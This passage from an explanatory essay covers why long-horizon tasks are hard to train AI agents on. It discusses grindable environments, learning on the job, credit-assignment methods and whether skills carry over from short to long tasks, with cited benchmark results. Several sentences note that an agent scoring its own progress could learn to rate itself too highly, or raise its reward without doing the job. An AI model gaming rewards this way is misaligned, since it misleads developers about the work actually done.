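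Patel's explanation is that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that the developer can run many attempts in parallel on copies of the setting that behave the same way every time. A thousand agents can work on a thousand identical copies of a program, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

Karpathy sets three conditions for practice, which Simon Willison's Weblog gives as "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable". Grindability covers the first two. When people call a task verifiable, they usually mean only that it is rewardable. Shopping on Amazon's real website is rewardable, but it is neither resettable nor efficient.

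Computer use is an imperfect test of the idea, because Patel mentions two other reasons for slow progress: models see relatively little good visual material in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Still, if the idea is right, agents should catch up quickly when developers build faithful copies of common websites and office programs. Patel expects this to happen once AI models can write the copies themselves.

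At present people do much of that work, and AI companies spend heavily on the resulting training environments, which give agents more tasks they can practise thousands of times. These environments work best when the whole setting is software, such as a replica of Gmail that a company can buy. The voters in an election or the judges in a court case can only be simulated, and the simulation may be wrong. Patel's examples of skills that agents can't practise this way also include building a business and trading profitably for a day. The trading example shows that a task can be hard to practise even when feedback is fast. The result arrives by evening, but the agent can't repeat the same day in the market.

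### Learning on the job

The work that agents already do for customers is the largest potential supply of long attempts. If a million copies of an agent each completed a nine-month job, the developer would see as many results as the imaginary budget would buy, and the customers would pay for the tokens. Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that serving them does almost nothing to improve the model.

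A few products do learn this way. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. The method is hard to extend to nine-month jobs because it relies on every user giving the same kind of signal almost immediately. Nine-month jobs would all be different, so there would be no sets of attempts at the same task to compare, and the lessons would still come from work begun nine months earlier.

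Newman adds two practical problems in Second Thoughts. If one copy learns accounting and another learns therapy, their weights will change in different directions, and merging them may spoil both. The accounting copy will also have learned private information about its clients, which the developer would somehow have to keep out of the shared model. Lambert, in Interconnects, worries instead that a company-owned model would learn too well from intimate conversations and become a far more powerful version of social media feeds.

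An agent can also learn on the job without changing its weights, by keeping a record of its work in its context. This already works to some extent and needs few examples. A new employee may take six months to become useful, so a model that could hold six months of work in its context might not need further training. Memory is one obstacle. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores 320 kilobytes per token of context. At that rate, a billion-token record would fill about 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress the record, and an agent can write summaries, though a summary may omit a detail that later matters.

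Several researchers therefore want to move the lessons into the weights. Patel describes one method, called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the developer uses the same model as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the full record of the session in its context. The student attempts a problem from the job, and at each token, training shifts its probabilities towards those the teacher would have given. With enough training, the student should behave as if it had the record in its context.

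The method needs no grader and provides a signal at every token, which addresses the shortage of bits. But it can only pass on what the model worked out during the session. If an agent sets the price of a new product and the session ends before the sales figures arrive, the student will learn to repeat the teacher's price, whether or not it was a good one. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 users might work with an agent for a week and then give it a thumbs up or down, which would decide whether the model keeps what it learned. That would filter out obvious failures, but a manager's opinion at the end of the week is a weak guide to how a launch will turn out a year later.

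The main danger in changing a model's weights is catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same weights for everything it can do, so an update that teaches it one company's procedures can damage unrelated abilities. The damage is worse when training changes the model more than the lesson requires, for example by making it memorise the transcript of every working day. Patel thinks reinforcement learning and self-distillation are safer because they change the model only as much as the task requires. If so, the small amount of information in a reward is partly an advantage.

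Opinions differ on how serious catastrophic forgetting is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, so the company's plans depend on his being right.

Adapters are a more modest solution. Thinking Machines notes that one server can hold many of them on top of a single unchanged model. A developer could give each customer its own adapter, which would protect the model's general abilities and keep each customer's private details separate. But the lessons from one customer's nine-month project would then stay with that customer. Each adapter would have to learn from a handful of results instead of the million pooled attempts that made deployment look promising.

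## Tracing a late result to the decisions that caused it

When a product launch fails after a year, the agent that ran it may have taken 5,000 actions, of which perhaps a dozen decided the outcome. The standard training method gives every action in an attempt the same credit or blame and relies on many attempts to average out the errors. Long tasks provide few attempts, so researchers have looked for ways to assign credit more precisely.

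### How one score reaches every step

Write θ for the model's weights and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the model takes action aₜ at step t in situation sₜ. An attempt τ has T steps and ends with a score R(τ). Training tries to raise the average score

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible attempts and P_θ(τ) is the probability of each one.

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to change the weights so that J rises fastest. New weights change how likely each attempt is but not what it scores, so ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ). Calculus gives ∇P = P ∇log P, which turns the sum into an average over attempts the model actually makes:

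∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]

The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because the weights don't affect them. The result is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − b) Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The baseline b is usually the average score of similar attempts. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

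Training calculates the change that would make each action in the attempt more likely, adds up these changes, and multiplies the total by how far the attempt scored above or below the baseline. Every action therefore gets the same multiplier. If a launch does better than average, training makes all 5,000 actions more likely, including the mistakes.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports a case of misplaced credit in web-browsing agents trained to imitate their own successful attempts. The researchers read the attempts of an agent with a 20-step limit and found that it at first associated high rewards with going back and trying random links. Its successful attempts contained these actions, so the agent learned them along with the useful ones.

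### Two toy cases

Suppose an agent picks at random between two options at each of T steps, and only one step affects the result. A success scores +1 and a failure −1. Training always pushes the agent towards the right option at the step that matters, but towards a random option at every other step.

After N attempts at a task of T steps, the average push is 1 at the step that matters and typically about 1/√N at each of the others. All the steps share the same weights, so the chance pushes add up to noise of about √(T/N). The signal equals the noise when N is about T, so a task ten times as long needs roughly ten times as many attempts.

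In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of growth for language-model agents, with the variance of the policy-gradient estimate rising nearly in proportion to the number of steps. Their derivation assumes that the result depends only weakly on any single action and that the steps' contributions are roughly uncorrelated. *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that no such rule holds universally, because the variance also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

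A learner that searched for the responsible step could do much better. In a 100-step task, an irrelevant step has only a 1 in 512 chance of correlating perfectly with the results of ten attempts, so the step that matters would usually be the only candidate left. Better credit assignment could therefore cut the number of attempts from about 100 to about ten. But the search works only if luck doesn't affect the results and the learner can recognise the same step in different attempts, and neither is true of a product launch.

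In the other, harsher toy case, the agent gets a reward only if all T steps succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of a reward is p^T under Sinha and colleagues' formula. If p is 0.99, that chance is 37% at 100 steps, 0.7% at 500 and 0.004% at 1,000. At least one of 64 attempts would succeed about a third of the time at 500 steps, but only about 0.3% of the time at 1,000.

In tasks where one wrong step means failure, a success shows that every step was right, but successes are rare and failures are misleading. Training on an attempt that goes wrong only at step 50 also makes the 49 correct actions before it less likely. In a simplified model of such tasks, *h1* (2025) proves that training directly on full-length tasks needs a batch of attempts that grows exponentially with task length. Rewarding each step or using a curriculum that starts with short tasks avoids this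 problem.

Small models run into this problem even on short tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, before any training on the tasks. When every earlier action was correct, the model chose the right next action 36–43% of the time. When it had to choose every action itself, it finished 10% of four-step tasks and none of the tasks with eight or 16 steps. The formula predicts about 3% at four steps and 0.03% at eight, so it underestimated success on the shortest tasks but correctly predicted almost none on longer ones.

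### What the theory leaves open

The toy cases describe particular ways of learning, and a better method might not suffer as tasks get longer. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that any method would need substantially more episodes to find a nearly optimal policy as the number of steps grew, even if the total reward never exceeded 1. Ruosong Wang and colleagues disproved this in 2020 with a method that needs a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with task length. In 2021, Zihan Zhang and colleagues achieved a similar result with an algorithm that is practical to compute.

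A combination lock shows how this is possible. The lock has 100 positions with two buttons at each, and pressing a wrong button ends the attempt. Opening it by pressing buttons at random would take about 10³⁰ attempts, but someone who writes down each wrong button needs at most 101, because each failure reveals the right button for one position.

These results assume a limited list of situations that the learner can recognise when it meets them again, and the number of episodes needed still grows with the size of that list. The lock has as many situations as steps, so a longer lock still takes more attempts. A language-model agent's situation includes everything it has read and done so far, so on a long project it will almost never be in exactly the same situation twice. The theorems show that length alone is not a fundamental barrier, but they don't establish how many product launches an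 agent would need. Their results are also measured in episodes, each of which could take a year.

### Changing only the number of steps

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a controlled study of step count, found that extra actions alone could destabilise a language model's training. The study used Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. labindex's *horizon length* lists Qwen3-1.7B as the main model, with further checks on a 4-billion-parameter model and on closed models such as GPT-5-mini.

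According to *The Hidden Wall* (2026), WisPaper's summary of the study, performance collapsed on the harder Sudoku levels, which had 20 to 30 empty cells, while training went better on the easier ones. The researchers attribute the instability to the agent rarely finding a successful sequence and to the score not showing which actions helped, the same two problems as in the toy cases.

Two changes made training stable again. The first let the agent take larger actions, such as filling three cells in one turn. WisPaper reports that this worked better when the model chose how many cells to fill than when the number was fixed. The second rewarded subgoals, such as completing one of the grid's 3×3 blocks.

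Larger actions help by giving each decision a larger share of the credit. If the model fills three cells of the puzzle at once, 30 cells take ten decisions instead of 30. The model may also do better when it considers related cells together. If it gets each cell right independently, though, grouping them doesn't change its chance of completing the puzzle.

This is the clearest evidence that extra steps can damage training even when nothing else about the task becomes harder. But the puzzle's result is immediate, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of delay. Subgoals also require someone to know what a correct partial result looks like, which is much easier for a Sudoku block than for the third month of a launch.

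### Learned value functions

Training can use a value function to credit a single step, by comparing its predictions of the final score before and after that step. If V is the prediction and rₜ is any reward received at step t, the credit for that step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where γ is a discount factor, often just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. If the estimated chance of a successful launch falls from 60% to 35% after the agent sets the price, the pricing decision gets a credit of about −0.25. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, combines these changes over several later steps, because some consequences take time to appear.

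An accurate value function would largely solve the toy case with one important step, because its prediction would change only at that step. But an accurate one is hard to get, because it has to learn from the same scarce final scores as the agent. If no attempt has ever succeeded, it will predict failure everywhere. Zheng and colleagues point out that it needs a warm-up period and that its early estimates are unreliable. For a language model, the value function is often a second model of similar size, which takes a lot of memory.

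Developers can train a value function to match final results, which are noisy, or to match its own prediction one step later. The second approach, called temporal-difference learning, can use stored attempts of any age. This would be valuable for work with slow results, where new attempts are expensive. But any error in a later prediction carries over to the earlier ones, and the errors build up along the task.

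Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data fixes this. They gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robot behaviour, 1,000 times more than usual. The tasks included moving several cubes in sequence and guiding a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below perfect. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

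They then looked for the cause using a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. One version of the method learned from predictions one step ahead, and the other from predictions 64 steps ahead, so it chained together far fewer predictions. The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Shortening the chain also improved results on many of the robot tasks, though no method mastered all four.

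The result applies most directly to learning from stored data. Most language-model training uses fresh attempts, and *Q-learning is not yet scalable* explains that methods that use fresh attempts suffer much less from accumulated error because they don't rely so strictly on one-step predictions, though their estimates are noisier. On slow tasks, developers must therefore choose between methods that can reuse old attempts and methods that handle length better but need new ones.

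Shortening the chain also has a drawback. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from short segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. For example, a learner that sees one month at a time would keep a heavy discount that improves every month's sales figures, even if the discount teaches customers never to pay full price.

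Length may be only part of the reason long tasks are hard to learn. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) trained agents to reach goals at different distances, and in some tests mixed in unrelated goals. The results suggest that learning depends on how strongly the goal and the action are related, and that distance matters partly because it tends to weaken that relation. If so, a long task whose result is closely related to early decisions could be easier to learn than a shorter one whose result isn't.

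### Process rewards

Process rewards usually come from a separate model that scores the latest action, given the history, by how promising it is or how much progress it made. Training that model requires examples of good and bad steps. People can label the steps, which is expensive. A program can also run many attempts from a given step and record how often they succeed, but only if it can restart the task from that step.

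*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent judge its own progress. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of whether the attempt is going well. Training converts a positive assessment into a reward of 0.1, a neutral one into 0 and a negative one into −0.1, then adds the total to the final score.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters.

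| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 86.7% | 59.3% | 71.9% |
| Agent also writes assessments | 91.4% | 62.6% | 77.3% |
| Assessments also count as rewards | 96.9% | 65.0% | 78.1% |

On ScienceWorld and WebShop, more of the gain came from writing the assessments than from rewarding them, probably because the assessments helped the agent choose its next action. The rewards also do less to trace results to particular steps than their step-by-step form suggests, because training adds them into one total for the attempt and still gives every step the same credit. But the total is more informative than a pass or a fail, and it can distinguish a promising failure from a hopeless one.

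An agent that assesses its own work could also learn to rate it too highly. In a 50-step attempt, 50 positive assessments would earn 5 points, while completing the task typically earns 1. Wang and colleagues therefore give the assessments no weight at first, increase the weight once the agent has had some practice, and reduce it again late in training. The final reduction turns the agent back toward completing the task, but this works only because a reliable final score is available.

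### Comparing the same moment in different attempts

GRPO, the common method of comparing several attempts at the same task, does without a value function. It computes the credit for attempt i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

using the scores of the whole group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a credit of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets that attempt's credit.

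GiGPO adds a comparison between individual steps. It finds points where different attempts reached an identical observation, such as the same page of search results, and compares how well the attempts went from there. If attempts that clicked one product usually succeeded and those that clicked another usually failed, clicking the first product gets more credit. A later method, HGPO, also accounts for how similar the attempts' histories were before that point.

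These comparisons are sometimes unreliable because only a few attempts pass through the same moment. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which adjusts how much weight to put on them. The method takes the probability the model gave to each response and computes how unusual the response was compared with the rest of the attempt. It then mixes the two kinds of credit:

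credit = (1 − λₜ) × whole-attempt credit + λₜ × step credit

The weight λₜ is 0.75 for a response of average unusualness and reaches 1 for one at least twice as unusual. The reasoning is that an unusual response is more likely to reflect a real choice between different actions. The calculation takes 0.09 seconds of a roughly 372-second training update.

The table shows that study's success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an older open model. ALFWorld tasks allow up to 50 steps and these WebShop tasks up to 15.

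| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 67.4% | 75.2% |
| HGPO | 92.5% | 94.8% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| GACA | 96.9% | 98.2% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The first three rows come from other papers with different training set-ups, so the table exaggerates the gain from better credit assignment. With only whole-attempt credit, the smaller model reached 85.9% on ALFWorld in GACA's own set-up, 13 points above the published GRPO figure. Step-level credit would therefore account for about 11 points of the 24-point gap between GRPO and GACA. The ALFWorld results also come from one training run per model size, scored at its best checkpoint.

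The internal comparisons are more convincing. Step credit alone gave 84.6% success, slightly worse than whole-attempt credit alone, and the best fixed mixture of the two gave 93.1%. When the researchers shuffled the unusualness scores among the steps of each attempt, success fell from 96.9% to 88.5%, so the benefit depended on which steps got the extra weight.

### Judging steps in hindsight

Another group of methods starts from the known result. Suppose an agent had a 10% chance of choosing a low price, but the chance would have been 30% among attempts that went on to succeed. The low price is then three times as common in successes as in attempts overall, so a hindsight method would triple its credit. The formula for this ratio is

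ρ = h(a | s, success) / π(a | s)

where h is the probability of the action given the eventual success.

Estimating h is the difficult part. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents HCAPO, a method that estimates h by showing the model the successful ending and recomputing how probable each action in the attempt would be. HCAPO divides each probability by the average for the attempt, limits extreme values, and adds the resulting step credit to the usual GRPO credit. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, HCAPO had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 66.1%. Spreading credit across neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%.

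HCAPO divides by the attempt's average as a shortcut. The formula compares the same action with and without knowledge of the result, but HCAPO compares different actions with each other, so it may give too much credit to a routine action that the model would have taken anyway.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid the extra pass through the model. Their method merges a group of attempts into a map in which each situation appears once, and estimates the chance of success from every point on it. If Φ(s) is that chance in situation s, and the action leads to s′, the hindsight ratio becomes

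ρ = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

An action that raises the chance of success from 20% to 60% has a ratio of 3. The method credits each step with the logarithm of its ratio, so actions that lower the chance of success get negative credit. It can also learn from the useful parts of failed attempts, if they pass through situations from which other attempts succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues report gains of up to 24.6 percentage points over GRPO on ALFWorld, and up to 4.7 over the best competing step-level method. The formula assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same consequence, which is reasonable in a simulated kitchen. But in a market, the same price can lead to different sales in different weeks, so the method could credit the agent for good luck.

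*Self-Credit* applies a rule to the turns that the agent cites as critical. If the agent cites similar turns in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, training gives those turns extra credit. If it cites them in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones, they may get extra blame. Turns cited in both kinds of attempt get no adjustment. This comparison is a safeguard, because an agent rewarded for its citations alone could cite every turn.

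The researchers tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require several searches to answer. It beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so those are leads of about seven and five questions. The method also led by 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance.

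### Crediting weights instead of steps

Zheng and colleagues propose using a form of evolution strategies, which avoids having to work out which step mattered. The method makes small random changes to all the model's weights, runs each altered model through the whole task, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. Each score applies to one altered model, however many steps it took, so the noise does not grow directly with the number of steps.

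In a Sudoku test with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method performed about as well as reinforcement learning when the puzzle had five or ten empty cells, and 12.5 percentage points better when it had 15. That fits the prediction that its advantage grows with length, but the test set had only 32 puzzles, so the lead is four puzzles. The method also has a search problem of its own, because it has to find useful changes among billions of weights, and it still works only if the altered models get different scores.

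### Beyond fifty steps

Most of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and many of the tasks take at most 50 steps. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so they should find successes to learn from on longer tasks. But some step-level methods rely on features of the benchmark tasks that longer tasks lack. GraphHCA gives no step credit when only one attempt has passed through a situation, and without step credit it works exactly like GRPO. On a month-long software project, two attempts might never reach the same situation after the first hour.

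*Self-Credit* relaxes this requirement by matching similar actions, such as searches that return many of the same documents. HCAPO and value functions don't need matching moments. They rely on what the model has already learned about the task, so their credit is only as accurate as that knowledge. A model that hasn't learned why launches fail will assign blame badly, and training will reinforce its errors.

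Better credit assignment also can't make up for a lack of successes. GRPO, *Self-Credit* and the hindsight methods all need at least one success in the group. Process rewards can rank attempts even when all of them fail, which makes them more useful for very long tasks. They are also riskier, because the agent may learn to raise its score without doing the job.

A trustworthy final score kept that risk under control in all these experiments. Wang and colleagues could phase out the agent's self-assessments after 80 training updates because the simulator could immediately check whether the agent had finished its chores. A developer training an agent on year-long launches would have to rely on step scores for a year before learning whether those scores had rewarded the right decisions, unless a surrogate measure reliably predicted the final result.

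## Whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones

Better credit assignment lets an agent learn more from each long attempt, but transfer from short tasks could make most long attempts unnecessary. If an agent learns on hour-long tasks to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, and those skills still work on a year-long project, the developer can do nearly all the training on short tasks, where attempts are cheap and results come quickly.

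Partial transfer would also help. Practice on short tasks might raise an agent's success rate on a long task from one in a thousand to one in forty, a rate some developers accept for training. The agent would still need some attempts at the long task, but it could start learning from them.

### Chaining short problems

*h1* builds long problems by chaining school-level word problems so that each depends on the answer to the one before. For example, a babysitter's pay in the first problem sets the price of a wallet in the second. The model receives the whole chain at once and gets a reward only if the final answer is right.

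One copy of a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a curriculum that started with single problems and worked up to chains of five. Other copies trained with the same computing power on a different mix of lengths. The table shows how often each copy solved chains of different lengths.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 6 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
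| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Practising single problems made the model better at single problems and barely helped with chains. This is a difficulty for the argument that developers can lengthen an agent's horizon just by reducing its error rate on short tasks. A model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve about 69% of pairs if its errors are independent, but the untrained model solved only 35%. *h1* accounts for the gap with an extra term:

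sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the chance that every answer up to problem j is right, and p is the chance of solving a problem on its own. The new term, σⱼ, is the chance of handling whatever the chain adds at problem j, such as keeping track of earlier answers. Training on single problems can raise p, but it gives the model no practice at the skills that σⱼ measures.

The curriculum worked because each stage prepared the model to learn the next. Training on chains of up to three problems raised success on chains of four, which the model had not yet practised, from 6.7% to 15.6%. The benefit shrank quickly as chains got longer, and the fully trained model solved only 3.5% of six-problem chains. Some of the skill carried over to other subjects. Success on a set of logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1% with the curriculum, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%.

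The proof in *h1* also shows why a curriculum gives an exponential saving. Successful attempts carry most of the useful information, so the strength of the training signal depends on the number of attempts in a batch (N) multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds (s). On full-length tasks, N has to grow as fast as s shrinks to keep the signal equally strong.

In the curriculum, the agent moves on to a longer task once it gets the newest step right with probability 1 − ε. To finish all H steps with probability c, it needs (1 − ε)^H ≥ c, so ε can be at most about −ln(c)/H. The batch then only has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, which is proportional to H.

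An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes about one attempt in 38,000. A curriculum with a target success rate of 50% requires an error rate of about 0.7% per step, so batches of very roughly 145 attempts might be enough.

However, the proof assumes that practice at shorter lengths cannot teach the skill that each new length adds, so the agent has to practise at every length, including the full one. This kind of curriculum makes long practice far more efficient but doesn't replace it, and 145 attempts would still be far too many for a product launch. In a separate experiment, *h1* found that training could use somewhat fewer long chains and more short ones without losing accuracy, if it used more computing power.

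*R-HORIZON* (2025) confirms that chains of problems are harder than results on the separate problems would suggest. Each later problem in its chains keeps its original numbers if the earlier answers are right, so chaining doesn't make the problems harder by changing their numbers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of problems from a mathematics competition when given them one at a time, but it got all five right in only 24.6% of five-problem chains. If its errors were independent, that figure would be about 51%. Models often stopped before answering every problem, and they seldom went back to correct an earlier answer.

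*R-HORIZON* then trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on single problems raised its score on one set of single problems from 93.6% to 95.6%, but lowered its score on eight-problem chains from 11.8% to 8.4%. Training on pairs raised the eight-problem score to 21.4%, and training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. Practice on short chains therefore helped with chains two to four times as long. The controlled study of step count also found that models trained with fewer, larger actions did better on longer versions of the same tasks.

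### Raising the time limit

Chained school problems are very different from real projects. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, a task that can take around 12 hours. The agent reads a paper, writes the code and runs the experiments, and another model marks the code against a detailed rubric.

The researchers first trained the agent to imitate runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. This raised its score on PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, from 38.6 to 55.9. They then used reinforcement learning in three stages, limiting each attempt to two hours, then four, then six. The score rose to 57.3 after the first stage, 58.7 after the second and 62.6 after the third.

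Before reinforcement learning, the agent already worked for nearly nine hours on a typical test paper. Training on two-hour attempts, which were much shorter than the real task, added only 1.4 points. The six-hour stage added 3.9 points, which suggests that longer practice helped more. But the agent had also had the most training by then, and Liu and colleagues don't report how it would have done with the same amount of extra training on two-hour attempts.

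The method also has two requirements that many long tasks don't meet. It needs a model that can already do the work, because most of the improvement came from imitation. It also needs a grader that can mark unfinished work, because a time limit isn't useful otherwise. A rubric can give partial marks to half-written code, but a product launch that stops after two weeks has hardly any results to mark.

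Skills from reproducing papers carried over modestly to other work. After reinforcement learning, the agent fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304. It also completed 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15.

### Where transfer breaks down

Skills can fail to transfer even when the long task contains only more of the same steps. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four-step jobs such as filtering and sorting tables. At each step the model saw every table produced so far and chose between two actions. After training it completed all 20 four-step test jobs, but only 5 of 20 eight-step jobs and none of the 20 sixteen-step jobs. Scarce rewards can't explain this, because the training data showed the right action at every step. A copy trained on sixteen-step jobs completed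 17 of 20, so the long jobs were learnable.

Much of the trouble came from the number of tables on display, which grows with the length of the job. When the researchers showed the contents of only the tables needed for the next action, the model trained on four-step jobs completed all 20 eight-step jobs and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step ones. It had learned how to choose an action but couldn't do so as old results accumulated.

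That display reveals part of the answer to the model, because whoever sets it up has to know which tables matter. Showing only the two newest tables requires no such knowledge, but the model again completed none of the 20 sixteen-step jobs when it saw only those two.

Larger models may be less fragile. A model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step jobs with everything on display and no training on such jobs. The researchers also trained this model on ScienceWorld tasks of up to 24 actions. It then completed 26 of 30 attempts at new tasks of that length, but only 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The longer tasks were also different kinds of science task, so length may not explain the lower completion rate. When the training data also included longer tasks, total completions fell from 46 of 90 to 27 of 90.

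Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied where agents learn to recover from errors. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 59,000 command-line runs by a stronger model. Different copies learned from only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each run. Each copy then attempted every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark eight times.

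| Tokens kept from each run | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

Training on longer excerpts helped agents recover from errors. In one task, the agent has to repair an old Fortran program that always fails to build at first, so it can succeed only by diagnosing an error. The model trained on the shortest excerpts succeeded in two of eight attempts, and the one trained on the longest succeeded in seven.

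Training on the longest excerpts also taught the agent to keep going when it should have stopped. On one task, collecting data from a website, the model trained on 8,000-token excerpts succeeded in all eight attempts, and the one trained on 16,000-token excerpts succeeded in five. In its failed attempts, the 16,000-token model often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then kept correcting it or broke the script. When the excerpts grew from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, results improved on 11 tasks and got worse on 13, although many of these differences are small enough to be chance.

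Dang and colleagues got better results by training on short excerpts before long ones. They started with 8,000 tokens per run, then continued with 16,000-token excerpts from half of the longer runs. The resulting model succeeded in 122 attempts after 39 hours of training, while the model trained on long excerpts throughout succeeded in 110 after 51 hours.

This study is weaker evidence against transfer than it may seem, because the opening of a long run differs from a complete short task. A ten-minute task can include both a mistake and its repair, but the first quarter of a long run may end before anything goes wrong. Developers who want agents to learn to recover from mistakes could therefore look for short tasks where mistakes tend to happen early.

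### What researchers infer about the largest models

The controlled experiments mostly use small models, and researchers disagree about how far skills carry over in the largest ones. In an essay on learning on the job for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes AI companies as betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach agents to keep making progress for weeks on open-ended work, despite errors and ambiguity.

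Patel's doubts rest partly on a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about why models get worse when their context is very long. Amodei said that if a company trains a model at a short context length and serves it at a longer one, "maybe you get these degradations." Patel takes this as a hint that reinforcement learning on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones, but adds that he may be reading too much into the remark.

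That caution seems right, because Amodei was talking about context length, which doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. In *Reasoning Cache*, the model alternates between reasoning and summarising, and can keep improving its answers when it reasons for about ten times as long as it did in training.

Other researchers think transfer already happens. Beren Millidge, one of three whom Patel (2026) interviewed in September for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, said that reinforcement learning already produces some of this kind of generalisation in practice. When asked what could still prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge said that models might become extremely good at whatever people put into a training environment without ever closing the gap to the real world, but thought this unlikely.

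According to a Chinese news summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, used the term "horizon generalization" in the same discussion while explaining why progress looks smooth. On a single task, a model's pass rate may jump from 0.5% to 90%. Across dozens of tasks, these jumps average out and, together with gains that carry over to longer tasks, look like steady improvement.

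Amodei and O'Neill offer no measurements to support their remarks, so what agents can already do is better evidence. Greenblatt's agents completed months' worth of work on large software projects. Developers rarely reveal how long their training tasks are, but they probably haven't run many training attempts at projects of that size. If they haven't, skills learned on shorter tasks carried over to much longer ones, at least in software that is easy to check.

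People can also doubt today's learning methods and still expect fast progress overall. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argued that current models lack basic learning abilities but still expected superintelligence by 2030.

### More steps or new kinds of difficulty

Long tasks have more steps than short ones, and they also bring difficulties that short tasks seldom include. For example, a client may change the goal halfway through, competitors may respond to a price cut, or a signed contract may rule out a better plan. An agent trained on short tasks might handle the extra steps well and still be unprepared for these difficulties.

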